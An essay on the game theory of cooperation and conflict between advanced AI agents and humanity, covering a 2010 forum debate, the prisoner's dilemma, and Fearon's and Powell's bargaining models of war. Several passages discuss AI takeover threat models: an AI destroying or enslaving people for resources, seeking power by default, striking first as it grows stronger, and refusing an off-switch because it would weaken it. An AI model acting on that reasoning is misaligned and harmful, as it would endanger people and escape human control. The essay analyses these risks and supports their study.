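# Cooperation versus conflict among advanced AI agents, and the value of diversity

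## What is claimed about cooperation and diversity, and who claims it?

An agent is a person, state or AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Advanced AI agents will deal with people and with one another, and any of those dealings could end in a bargain or a fight. Which to expect is partly a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Some writers on AI are optimistic because they think a powerful AI gives up almost nothing by cooperating, while conflict destroys things it could have used. Some of them add that an AI that wiped out other kinds of minds would endanger itself.

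### An argument on Less Wrong

Both claims appear in one sentence of an online argument from the autumn of 2010, which began with a blog post by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Its "Scary Idea", as Goertzel reconstructed it, was that an advanced AI built without a proof of its friendliness would probably improve itself very fast and end up with values that leave no room for people. Goertzel didn't accept the premises. Readers of Less Wrong, a forum devoted to rationality, discussed the post in a long thread of the same name, and one of them went further than arguing that the risk was overstated.

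That commenter was almost certainly Mark Waser, who also worked on AI. The forum comments collected with Waser's post *SIAI, Yudkowsky, Friendly AI, CEV, and Morality* include other remarks from the same side of the argument, and in one of them the commenter claims to be the author of a 2008 conference paper by Waser.

Waser held that beyond a certain point intelligence requires empathy, because the consequences of lacking it are too severe for the AI itself. By consequences he meant lost opportunities. An AI that destroyed humanity would stupidly, in his view, give up an open-ended series of mutually profitable dealings for one modest gain. His argument did not rely on people punishing the AI, and he granted in the thread that humanity could not punish a sufficiently powerful machine.

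Waser allowed some exceptions: an agent with a single goal, an agent about to achieve everything it wants, and an agent somehow guaranteed to stay far more powerful than everyone else. A commenter called pjeby objected that this last "edge case" was the case under discussion. He argued that superhuman AI is worrying *because* it might be far more powerful than everyone else, and that leaving this case out is like skipping the fire code because most buildings aren't on fire. Waser replied that no AI could obtain such a guarantee, though one might wrongly believe it had, which would be "very dangerous for us". He then argued that the downside of cooperating with a cooperating entity is "VERY minimal", so an AI would be foolish to destroy humanity for no reason. In the same sentence, he added that doing so would endanger the AI itself, since "something bigger and smarter" might object to "such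 a diversity-decreasing act".

Waser received harsh replies. Pjeby had already asked how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium. Waser said he had none, because nobody can play positive-sum games (games in which both sides can gain) with *E. coli*. This answer weakened his case, because it makes human survival depend on people being more useful to a superintelligence than a bacterium is to a person. Pjeby objected that people feel nothing for individual bacteria partly because they can always culture more. An AI that foresaw some future use for humans could likewise keep human DNA on file, "with a modification or two to make us more pliable".

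Waser preferred to compare people with dogs, which cooperate with humans and benefit from it. When asked what people would do for an advanced AI, he said that dogs don't know what they do for us either, so he shouldn't be expected to list what we would do for an AI. Another commenter said they knew of no dog lover who kept six billion pets.

The same commenter also pointed out that enslavement can itself be the solution to a bargaining problem, and is the one to expect when one side has much better threats than the other. So even an AI that prefers a deal to a fight might offer a deal that people would hate. Waser tended not to distinguish the claim that an AI will cooperate from the claim that it will treat us well.

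### What cooperating costs

One of the replies went after the word "minimal", using the best-known example in game theory. Call the value of an outcome to an agent, measured by that agent's own goals, its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma two agents each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual numbers, the payoffs are as follows, A's first:

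| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone.

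Waser wrote specifically of cooperating with a *cooperating* entity, which removes the fear of being cheated. But according to the reply, A still gives something up. If A is certain that B will cooperate, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, so A loses 2 by cooperating. Trust doesn't reduce that loss, and if anything a trusting partner is the most tempting one to cheat.

The commenter also counted the risk of betrayal as a drawback of cooperating, and it is one. Let *p* be the probability that B cooperates. A then averages 3*p* by cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, by defecting. If *p* falls from 1 to 0.9, the expected payoff from cooperating falls from 3 to 2.7. But the expected payoff from defecting falls too, from 5 to 4.6, so the advantage of defecting, 1 + *p*, shrinks slightly, from 2 to 1.9. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, then, A does better by defecting even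 when B is certain to cooperate, so doubt isn't what ruins cooperation.

Once the temptation to betray a cooperator is removed, doubt about the partner can still prevent cooperation. Suppose an outside power takes 3 points from any agent that betrays a cooperator. Betrayal now yields 2 points, less than the 3 for mutual cooperation, so an agent that is sure its partner will cooperate will do the same. If the agent instead thinks its partner will cooperate with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* points from cooperating and 1 + *p* from defecting, so cooperating is better only if *p* is above one half. Below that, the lower *p* is, the more the agent can expect to lose by cooperating rather than defecting. Two agents that would both prefer to cooperate can therefore end up defecting only because they mistrust each other.

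The "something bigger and smarter" in Waser's second claim is an enforcer, and it works much like that imaginary fine. If an AI believed in it firmly enough, the 2 points of temptation would no longer matter. Waser's argument therefore depends more on the claim about diversity than it first seems to. Without an enforcer, or some substitute for one, "minimal cost" is false of any situation like the one in this table.

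Waser's best argument that this table doesn't describe the situation is that cooperation "continues adding utility the longer it goes on", and agents who expect to meet again can punish a betrayal later. Repeated interaction does change the incentives, but only if the betrayed partner survives to punish the betrayer, and humanity could not punish an AI that had destroyed it.

### The older positions

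The forum quarrel repeated a disagreement that was already a few years old. In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a talk on what he called the basic AI drives, and he later posted the transcript (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares 2016) summarizes the idea with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. There will be fewer paperclips if someone destroys the machine or changes its goals, so it has reason to prevent both. More energy and matter mean more paperclips, so it also has reason to gather all it can. Almost any goal would give a machine the same reasons, including a benevolent one. An AI told to cure cancer might, even if it had no hatred of people, build more and more robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere.

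Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined one version of Omohundro's claim, that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, and found "at least an element of truth" in it. Tarsney also warned that the claim might not predict much, since there isn't always a way to rank an agent's options.

J. Storrs Hall had taken a more optimistic view in 2007. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report that Hall suggested powerful AI systems would behave ethically to gain from trade. Hall even wrote that "in a surprisingly strong sense, ethics and science are the same thing." The argument about trade relies on comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at every task has limited time and hardware, so it can gain by leaving people the tasks where its lead is smallest and trading for the results.

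Someone on the Less Wrong thread also argued for cooperation from comparative advantage, and a commenter named Nesov gave what seems to be a real rebuttal. Comparative advantage shows that trading with a less efficient partner is better than ignoring it, but not that trading is better than taking the partner apart and building something more productive from the pieces. Human traders seldom have that option, so economists can usually leave it out.

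Waser wrote *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008) partly in answer to Omohundro. Its central claim, as quoted by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, is that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". An attractor is a state toward which a system tends to move once it gets near enough. Waser summarized the reasoning in later forum comments: having goals is good for survival, cooperating is good for achieving goals, and morality seems to be about promoting cooperation, so intelligent creatures should drift toward morality. Waser thought that if almost any agent has reason to gather resources, it also has reason to get along with others.

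The most useful early criticism is in *Ethics as an Attractor* (Goertzel 2008), which is sympathetic to the idea and finds it plausible for societies whose members have roughly equal abilities. Among humans, an oppressed class can eventually revolt because its members are about as capable as their rulers. If one group were far more capable, Goertzel thought, the society might settle just as naturally into ethical behavior within each group and exploitation of the weaker group by the stronger. He added that there may be other attractors, so a society that almost has ethics may go on to develop it, while one with a different starting point may develop in another direction.

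Waser replied in the comments that slavery ended because it was less profitable in the long run than ethical cooperation, not because the slaves revolted. Whether or not that is accurate history, Goertzel had the stronger argument, because enslaved people were never less capable than their owners, so slavery doesn't show how a much more capable group would treat a less capable one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares later found a similar limit on cooperation in a formal model, where a powerful agent trades only while it gains more from trading than from taking.

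Waser did not think every intelligent machine would be safe. In a later paper, *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser warned that an artificial self built without a good blueprint could threaten humanity's existence. Waser also discussed giving it moral emotions that it could no more edit than people can edit theirs, a safeguard that would be unnecessary if morality were bound to emerge anyway.

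### Whose danger, and which diversity?

"Existential risk" normally means a risk of human extinction, or of a catastrophe that people survive but that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Waser used the phrase differently, for a risk to the *AI*, and the two risks can vary independently. Even if he was right that something stronger would eventually punish an AI for destroying humanity, this would protect people only if the AI knew it and cared about it in time. An AI that wrongly thought nothing could challenge it would destroy humanity first, and the punishment would come too late to help anyone.

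"Diversity" also has two meanings. Agents can differ in their values, meaning what they want, or in their design, meaning how they are built, trained and informed, and therefore in the mistakes they make. Five copies of one AI model working for five rival companies have opposed aims, but a trick that fools one will probably fool them all. If a single company uses five differently built models, they share an aim, and there is a fair chance that one will notice what another has missed.

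People who hope that variety will make AI safe often rely on either different interests or different designs without saying which. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a response to the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, describes the book as very optimistic that AIs will cooperate, and as expecting a variety of them to reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. Checks and balances need parties with different interests, so that each has a reason to stop the others from taking too much, but those differences also give them reasons to fight. Protection against a shared blind spot requires agents with different designs, though they could agree about everything else.

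Waser's "diversity-decreasing act" would remove both kinds of diversity at once, since humans have different goals from an AI and think differently. Pjeby's remark about keeping DNA on file is also a problem for Waser's argument. If the stronger party values diversity as information, a good archive might satisfy it without any living people. The argument protects living people only if the stronger party values living minds, with their own goals and their own ways of making mistakes.

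These claims raise two questions. Does an advanced AI have good reason to cooperate, both with its equals and with those far weaker than itself, because fighting would leave it worse off or put it in danger? And could a loss of diversity among AI systems or among people itself become an existential risk, or does more diversity make catastrophe more likely under some conditions?

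## When is cooperating cheaper than fighting?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by defecting whatever the other does. Waser's best reply was that an AI and humanity would deal with each other for a long time. That reply works in many cases, and game theorists can say fairly exactly which ones.

### When a betrayed partner can hit back

Suppose A and B play the earlier game repeatedly, without knowing which round will be the last. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Each also values a point in the next round at only *d* of a point now, where *d*, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The discount factor can represent either impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematics is much the same either way.

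If A always cooperates, it gets 3 in every round. Discounted, that comes to 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). If A defects straight away, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, and so

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

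A gains 2 points once by defecting and then loses 2 points in every later round. When *d* is one half, all the later rounds together weigh as much as the present one, so the gain and the loss cancel. Waiting to defect doesn't help A, because the game ahead is the same from every round.

The threat is also believable, because neither side has to hurt itself to carry out the punishment. Once A expects B to defect forever, A can do no better than defect too. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit this kind of strategy to the economist James Friedman. They also give a prisoner's dilemma in which the threshold is again one half. Below it, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect every round.

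In theory, the threat of punishment can't sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. They will defect in that round, since no punishment can follow. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the start. In practice, people often cooperate through long games with a fixed end. One explanation is that each player thinks the other might return cooperation, and so has reason to appear cooperative until near the end.

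The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested repeated play in the early 1980s by inviting people to submit computer programs for the game. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won a tournament of 14 entries and then a second one of 63. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code working again and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. The other entries favored it, though, because many entrants had seen it win the first tournament and had written programs that would cooperate with it. On average, the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves.

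Tit for tat finished outside the top 16 in a field of 272 strategies. Most of the leaders were programs trained by an algorithm, and they seem to have done well partly by exploiting weaker players while cooperating with strong ones. Tit for tat also does badly when players make mistakes. If two copies play each other and one defects by accident, they can keep taking turns to retaliate. If such accidents keep happening, their average payoff in a long game falls from 3 to 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. Axelrod's tournaments are therefore good evidence that cooperation *can* do well among self-interested players, but weak evidence that the most capable player will be kind.

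### The other equilibria

Patience does not guarantee cooperation. Two agents who always defect are also in equilibrium, however much they value the future, because neither can gain by being the only one to cooperate. In the two-player version of the folk theorem that Fudenberg and Maskin proved, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than the minimum the other can force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1 point a round, which either player can secure by always defecting.

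Some of these equilibria are very lopsided. Suppose A defects every other round, B always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern leads both to defect forever. A averages 4 points a round and B averages 1.5. B does worse than under full cooperation but better than under permanent defection, so B will accept the arrangement if *d* is at least 0.85. It could reasonably be described as stable and peaceful, but also as extortion of B. Repetition makes many arrangements possible, and it doesn't guarantee that the agents will settle on a fair one.

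### When one betrayal ends the game

All of this assumes that the betrayed partner is still there in the next round. Suppose instead that if A defects while B cooperates, B is permanently eliminated and A keeps B's resources. A still gets 5 points in that round, then *v* points in every later round. Compared with cooperating forever, A gains 2 points immediately and *v* − 3 points in each later round.

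If *v* is 1, A is no better off alone than under permanent defection, and the old threshold of one half still holds. If *v* is 2, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least two thirds. If *v* is 3 or more, no amount of patience can sustain cooperation, because A gains from the betrayal now and loses nothing later. Above 3, patience makes betrayal more attractive, because a patient agent gives more weight to the later rounds it spends alone. With *v* at 4, the total gain from betrayal is 3 points when *d* is 0.5 and 11 points when *d* is 0.9.

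Waser's appeal to "continued" cooperation is therefore a claim about *v*, namely that an AI would gain less from humanity's resources on its own than alongside humanity. However long the relationship lasts, whether this is true depends on what people could still offer a far stronger AI.

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon makes the same point about war with a story of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they left each other alone than had a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated interaction doesn't help, however long they expect to live in the same town, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

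Some experimental evidence suggests that caring about the future can encourage fighting. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) studied rivals who could not make enforceable agreements about arms, and whose later positions would depend heavily on whether they fought or settled. They predicted that open conflict would become more likely as the future mattered more, and their laboratory subjects behaved as predicted. Tingley describes a similar effect when one side expects its bargaining strength to change. A side that could be at a disadvantage in a later round has more reason to fight now if it thinks that round is more likely to happen.

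This reversal doesn't hold for every kind of fight. Conventional models assume that conflict does the same damage however heavily the two sides are armed. *The Costs of Conflict* argues that it is more reasonable to assume the damage grows with the arms, and that cooperation is then more likely. That seems right for many wars between people. It is less reassuring about an attack that disables the victim before it can use its weapons, since the attacker would then escape most of the damage.

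### Why there is usually a deal better than war

Even when nobody can count on punishing a betrayal later, fighting may be worse for both sides than a settlement. Fearon began from the fact that wars destroy things, so both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of land or wealth the war produced. He then asked when there is a division that both sides would accept instead of fighting, given that neither knows who would win.

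Suppose A and B dispute 100 units of some resource. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A would win with probability 0.7, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units from the fighting itself.

A expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting, so it should turn down any offer below 60. B wins with probability 0.3 and expects 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, so it should turn down any split that gives A more than 80. Any split that gives A between 60 and 80 leaves both sides better off than war would, and these splits make up the bargaining range. At exactly 60 or 80, one side is indifferent. The range is 20 units wide because war would destroy 20 units that a peaceful deal leaves for the two sides to share.

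More generally, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B, all as fractions of the prize. The bargaining range for A's share then runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. As long as fighting costs either side anything, *p* + *b* is larger than *p* − *a*.

The model also shows that to explain why war is rational for both sides, one must explain why they couldn't find a deal, as well as why one of them expects to gain. Suppose each side holds 50 units, and A expects 60 from a war while B expects 20. A prefers war to the way things are, and many scholars would have concluded from this that war is rational for A. But both sides would prefer a deal in which B hands over 15 units, since that would leave A with 65 and B with 35.

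Fearon needed three substantive assumptions for this result, besides the assumption that war costs both sides something:

- **There is a true probability that A would win, and both sides know that there is.** They may disagree about what it is, and if both are too optimistic they may fail to see the range, but it still exists.
- **Neither side likes to gamble over the stakes.** Each is at least as happy with a certain half of the prize as with an even chance of all or nothing. If the sides actively dislike risk, the range gets wider.
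- **The sides can divide the prize finely enough for some split to fall inside the range.**

Fearon thought none of these assumptions was especially demanding for states. In his view, few leaders have had a compulsive gambler's taste for risk, though Hitler may have. Some prizes, such as the Spanish throne, can't be divided, but states can usually balance a deal with money or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, for example. Mafia families have also apparently avoided damaging wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

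The second assumption is less obviously true of every AI. Imagine an AI whose goal requires at least 90 of the 100 units and which gets nothing from having less. A peaceful split that gives it 80 units is worthless to it, so it would rather fight for a 70% chance of getting everything. Intelligence alone does not rule out such goals.

The size of the stakes also matters, because Fearon measured the costs of war relative to the value of winning. If A and B fought the same war over a prize ten times as large, each side's cost on this scale would be 1 instead of 10, and the bargaining range would shrink from 20 units to 2.

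### How little a deal can give the weaker side

If A were much stronger, with a 0.99 probability of winning, and war would cost each side only 0.5, A would expect 99 − 0.5 = 98.5 from fighting and B would expect 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The table compares this case with the previous one and with Fearon's own example, in which two evenly matched sides would each pay 20 to fight.

| A's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | A expects from war | B expects from war | A's share in a peaceful deal | B's share in a peaceful deal |
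|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 30 to 70 |
| 70% | 10 | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 | 20 to 40 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 98.5 | 0.5 | 98.5 to 99.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

In the last row, both sides still prefer a peaceful deal to war, but B gets between 0.5 and 1.5 units out of 100. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, B should expect 0.5, which is no better than what it would get on average by fighting a war it would almost certainly lose.

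Even if both sides lose less through peace than through war, the weaker side may still do badly. In the last row, peace is good for A largely because A concedes so little. Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, whom Baliga and Sjostrom quote, wrote in 1985 that both parties to a war would usually have been better off "if the expected loser compensated the expected victor" without fighting. Such a bargain is efficient, but it also amounts to paying tribute.

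The weaker side can even prefer total surrender to war. If the war would cost B 5 units instead of 0.5, B expects to end up at −4 by fighting, so it would rather surrender everything. Surrender then counts as a settlement that both sides prefer to war. Fearon's model therefore supports the Less Wrong commenter's point about enslavement.

The peace is also fragile in the last row, because avoiding war saves only 1 unit in total. B's true chance of winning is 1%. If B believes it is above 2%, B will demand more than the 1.5 units A is willing to give. In the 70% case, B could overestimate its chance by as much as 20 percentage points before demanding more than A would accept. Mistakes like this are one reason rational agents may fight even when peace would leave both better off.

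B's best possible share is its own chance of winning plus A's losses from the war. In the last row, that is 1 + 0.5, or 1.5 units. If B still had only a 1% chance of winning but could inflict losses of 20 units on A, A would expect just 79 units from fighting, and B could get as much as 21 in a peaceful deal. A side with almost no hope of winning can still get a fairly good deal if it can inflict heavy losses on the other side.

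## If peace is cheaper, why would rational agents still fight?

If rational agents fight when a deal would have left both better off, something must have kept them from making it. Fearon mainly blamed private information and commitment problems. Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other doesn't. In a commitment problem, a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. Fearon gave less weight to prizes that can't be divided.

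In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni extended this list to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. They added miscoordination, in which good deals exist but the two sides aim at different ones. Fearon had left this out by assuming that agents will settle on an efficient arrangement if one exists, meaning one that can't be made better for one side without making it worse for the other. The paper also separates out agents that fight because they prefer fighting.

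### Secrets that are dangerous to share

Suppose A and B dispute 100 units, and a war would cost each side 10. A is either strong, with a 0.9 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.5 chance. A knows which it is, but B thinks the two are equally likely. B makes one final offer.

A expects 80 from war if it is strong and 40 if it is weak. If B offers 80, A accepts in either case and B keeps 20. If B offers 40, a weak A accepts and B keeps 60. A strong A fights, which leaves B with an expected 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0. The low offer is worth 30 to B on average and the high offer only 20, so a rational B makes the low offer even though it knows this will lead to war half the time.

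A strong A would like to tell B that it is strong, but a weak A would make the same claim, so B has no reason to believe it. The problem would go away if A could prove its strength without giving anything up, because a strong A would offer the proof and B would take silence as a sign of weakness. With many levels of strength, the strongest reveal themselves, which leaves the next strongest with no reason to hide, and so on down, in a process economists call unraveling.

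Unraveling can fail when proving one fact means revealing another. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent can't reveal its chance of winning without also revealing a secret military technology. The agent might disclose both if its rival first commits not to exploit the disclosure, and the two could then settle the dispute by a lottery weighted by their true chances of winning. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved in 2022 that agents able to do this always have an efficient equilibrium available. If they still fight over a secret, either they can't make that kind of commitment or the information is too complicated to disclose.

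Private information explains how wars start better than it explains why they last. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), cites Fearon's later count of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Seventy of them lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, by which time the fighters usually understood each other's strength and resolve quite well. Powell also thinks Britain grew more willing to fight Hitler as it became surer that nothing it could accept would satisfy him, which contradicts the usual account that Britain went to war in 1939 because it was unsure what would satisfy him.

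### When growing power ruins a promise

Powell therefore studied wars between sides that have no secrets from each other. Suppose A and B will divide 100 units now and another 100 later, and B is growing stronger. If they fight now, A wins with probability 0.7, and the winner takes all 200 units. If they wait, A's chance of winning falls to 0.1, and only the second 100 units are left to fight over. Each side loses 10 units in a war, whenever it happens.

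Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to A. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most 100 now. Later, B could get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 by fighting, so B won't accept less than 80, and A can get at most 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to A, so A attacks.

B expects 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from that war. Both would be better off if A took all 100 units now and 40 later, which would give A 140 in total and B 60. But when the time came to hand over the 40 units, B could get 80 by fighting, and A can foresee this. B's future strength hurts B today because B can't make a binding promise not to use it.

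The result depends on the numbers. If A's later chance were 0.2, B could insist on only 70 later. If A then dictated the terms, peace would be worth up to 130 to A, the same as war. If B dictated them, A would get 10 later, or 110 in total, and would attack.

Powell generalized this. The bargaining surplus is everything there is to divide minus what each side could secure by fighting now. Here it is 200 − 130 − 50 = 20, the combined cost of a war. War becomes unavoidable if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than the surplus from one period to the next. B's amount grows by 30, from 50 to 80, which exceeds the surplus. With the later chance at 0.2, it grows by exactly 20, which is why that case is a tie.

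The risk of war depends on how far power shifts in each period, so a slow rise is less dangerous than a sudden one. Powell also analyzed the case of very patient sides that divide a steady flow of benefits indefinitely and expect one shift in power. If a war would destroy a fraction *d* of the benefits, the declining side attacks when its chance of winning is about to drop by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). That threshold is 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and about 11 points if it would destroy a tenth.

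First-strike advantages work in much the same way. A side that negotiates gives the other the chance to attack first. Suppose A and B are equally strong, but whichever attacks first wins 65% of the time, and a war destroys 20 of the 100 units. Each side then expects 0.65 × 80 = 52 units from attacking first, and no division of 100 units gives 52 to both.

Peace can also fail without a shift in power if it costs too much to maintain. Suppose two patient states must together spend 30% of their resources on arms forever to deter each other, while a war would destroy only 20%. Powell calculates that at least one of them does better by attacking, because if it wins, it can stop paying for deterrence. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union might push the United States into war or dictatorship.

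### Indivisible prizes and incompatible demands

Two factions may both want the same holy site and refuse any compensation for losing it. Fearon thought such cases could explain a war in principle. Powell replied that the factions could still draw lots. If one faction would win a war with probability 0.7, a draw at the same odds gives each faction the same chance of getting the site as a war would, without the deaths. But the loser of the draw can still go to war, so Powell sees an indivisible prize as another commitment problem.

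He extended the argument to agents that like risk. An AI might prefer fighting for a 70% chance of all 100 units to accepting 80, but it would do better with a 70% chance in a lottery, because a lottery destroys nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk taxonomy has a separate entry for indivisible prizes when the agents can't use a lottery. Powell's classification seems more useful, because the hard part of a lottery is getting the loser to accept the result.

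Rational agents can also fight because they fail to coordinate, even if neither hides information or would break a promise. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to demand 70 of the 100 units or be flexible. If both are flexible, they get 50 each. If only one demands 70, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both demand 70, they fight, and each can expect 20.

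Let *q* be the probability that B is flexible. A expects 70*q* + 20(1 − *q*) from demanding 70 and 50*q* + 30(1 − *q*) from being flexible, so demanding 70 is better if *q* is above one third. If each side thinks there is an even chance that the other will be flexible, both demand 70 and get 20 each. Being smarter doesn't obviously help, since each side is trying to predict an opponent that is trying to predict it.

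### Is the list complete?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue that their list is complete. They first ask whether the agents are in equilibrium. If they are, and the result is wasteful, there are two possibilities. Either no efficient equilibrium existed, because of private information, an inability to commit, or a prize that could not be divided or allocated by lottery, or one existed and the agents settled on a worse one. The second happens, for example, when two agents that would both prefer to cooperate defect because they mistrust each other. Clifton et al. think advanced agents are unlikely to make that mistake.

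If the agents aren't in equilibrium, either each was trying for an efficient outcome but they failed to coordinate, as in the example of the two demands, or at least one of them wasn't trying for an efficient outcome. An agent might refuse to cooperate even conditionally because it fears that its counterpart punishes conditional cooperators. The authors call this implausible but can't rule it out.

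The argument is sound within its limits, mostly because each step divides the remaining cases in two. That kind of completeness has fairly limited value, since it doesn't show which causes are common. The argument also applies only to single agents that maximize their expected payoffs.

Powell shows that when a side is not a single agent, whoever controls it may choose war even though a deal would be better for the side as a whole. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10 of the 100 units in dispute and give the winner the rest. Whichever faction is in power takes 80% of what the state has, and the other faction gets 20%. The ruling faction is certain to stay in power if the state wins a war, but has only an even chance of staying in power if there is peace. It expects 0.7 × 90 × 0.8 = 50.4 units from war. The best peaceful offer the other state would make is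 73 units, of which the faction expects half, or 36.5, so it chooses war.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) describes a cause of conflict that the taxonomy doesn't name. Two sides might analyze the same evidence so differently that they disagree about who is likely to win. Disclosure won't help, because neither side is hiding anything. This seems a serious omission from a list meant for AI systems, because agents with different designs may also reason differently.

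### Agents that don't mind a war

So far, each side has wanted only its own share. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as wanting to frustrate what others want for its own sake. A spiteful agent doesn't count all of a war's damage as a loss, because some of it falls on its enemy.

In the earlier example, A had a 70% chance of victory, each side lost 10 units by fighting, and the bargaining range was 20 units wide. If both sides also subtract half a point for every unit the other side ends up with, the range shrinks to less than 7 units. If they subtract a full point, it disappears, because each side values the other's loss as much as it regrets its own. If only A is this spiteful, a range of 10 units remains, but the least A will accept rises from 60 to 70. A single spiteful agent can therefore get better terms without starting a war,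 which is one reason to worry that spite could be advantageous.

An unforgiving agent may be reasonable until someone wrongs it, and then value revenge more than anything a settlement could offer. It may refuse to make peace even if the offense was an accident or a misunderstanding. An agent that likes risk is less of an obstacle to peace if the sides can hold a binding lottery, but it is dangerous if they can't, because war may be the only gamble available.

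Probably nobody would build agents like these on purpose, but training could favor them if it rewards an agent for beating others instead of for its own score. In a close contest, an agent can win by giving up 1 point to make its rival lose 3. To prevent this in tournaments, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* proposes that organizers divide the entrants at random into two groups, have each entrant play only against the other group, and rank it only within its own. Entrants then gain nothing from their opponents' losses, though the tournament is somewhat less informative.

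*Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, from Springer Nature Communities, reports that relative advantage can similarly let spite spread in evolution, but only if the harm falls disproportionately on individuals who aren't spiteful. Whether training on relative scores produced spite would therefore depend partly on which agents interacted with each other.

Macé and his co-authors recommend filtering out human feedback that might reward spite and avoiding selection on relative performance. Others could exploit an AI known to be less spiteful, but *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* concludes that this risk does not make the effort harmful overall, partly because others would first have to notice the change.

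### Why war between AIs and people might be especially likely

Goldstein applied the bargaining model to AIs that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He argued that several of the common causes of war would be unusually strong between such AIs and people.

One reason rational agents might still fight is that they disagree about who would win. Developers measure AI capabilities with tests, and there is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice exam into a chance of military victory. There has been no war between AIs and people to learn from, and familiar weapons may have different effects. A biological weapon, for example, does nothing to a computer. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in situations unlike those they were trained on.

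Goldstein recognized that two sides can find a question equally hard and still agree on the odds. He still saw reasons to expect disagreement: AIs and people may analyze evidence differently, there is an incentive to bluff when so little is certain, and people tend to be overconfident. People who assume that AIs will always be docile may put their own chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

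Rational agents can also fight because power is shifting between them. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, and some abilities have appeared suddenly. AIs may also help to build better AIs, which could speed up this improvement. By Powell's reasoning, people would be the declining side and have a motive to attack early, so the AIs would have a motive to strike first. Some obvious compromises would also shift power. Letting an AI improve itself a little would make it a little stronger, and an AI that accepted an off-switch would become much weaker.

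Goldstein's last main cause affects how bad a war would get more than whether it would start. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often limit a war by relying on focal points, which are conspicuous places to stop that each side expects the other to notice. A coastline can serve as one, and so can the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein gives the following payoffs, with Row's first:

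| | Column fights a limited war | Column fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights a limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **Row fights a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

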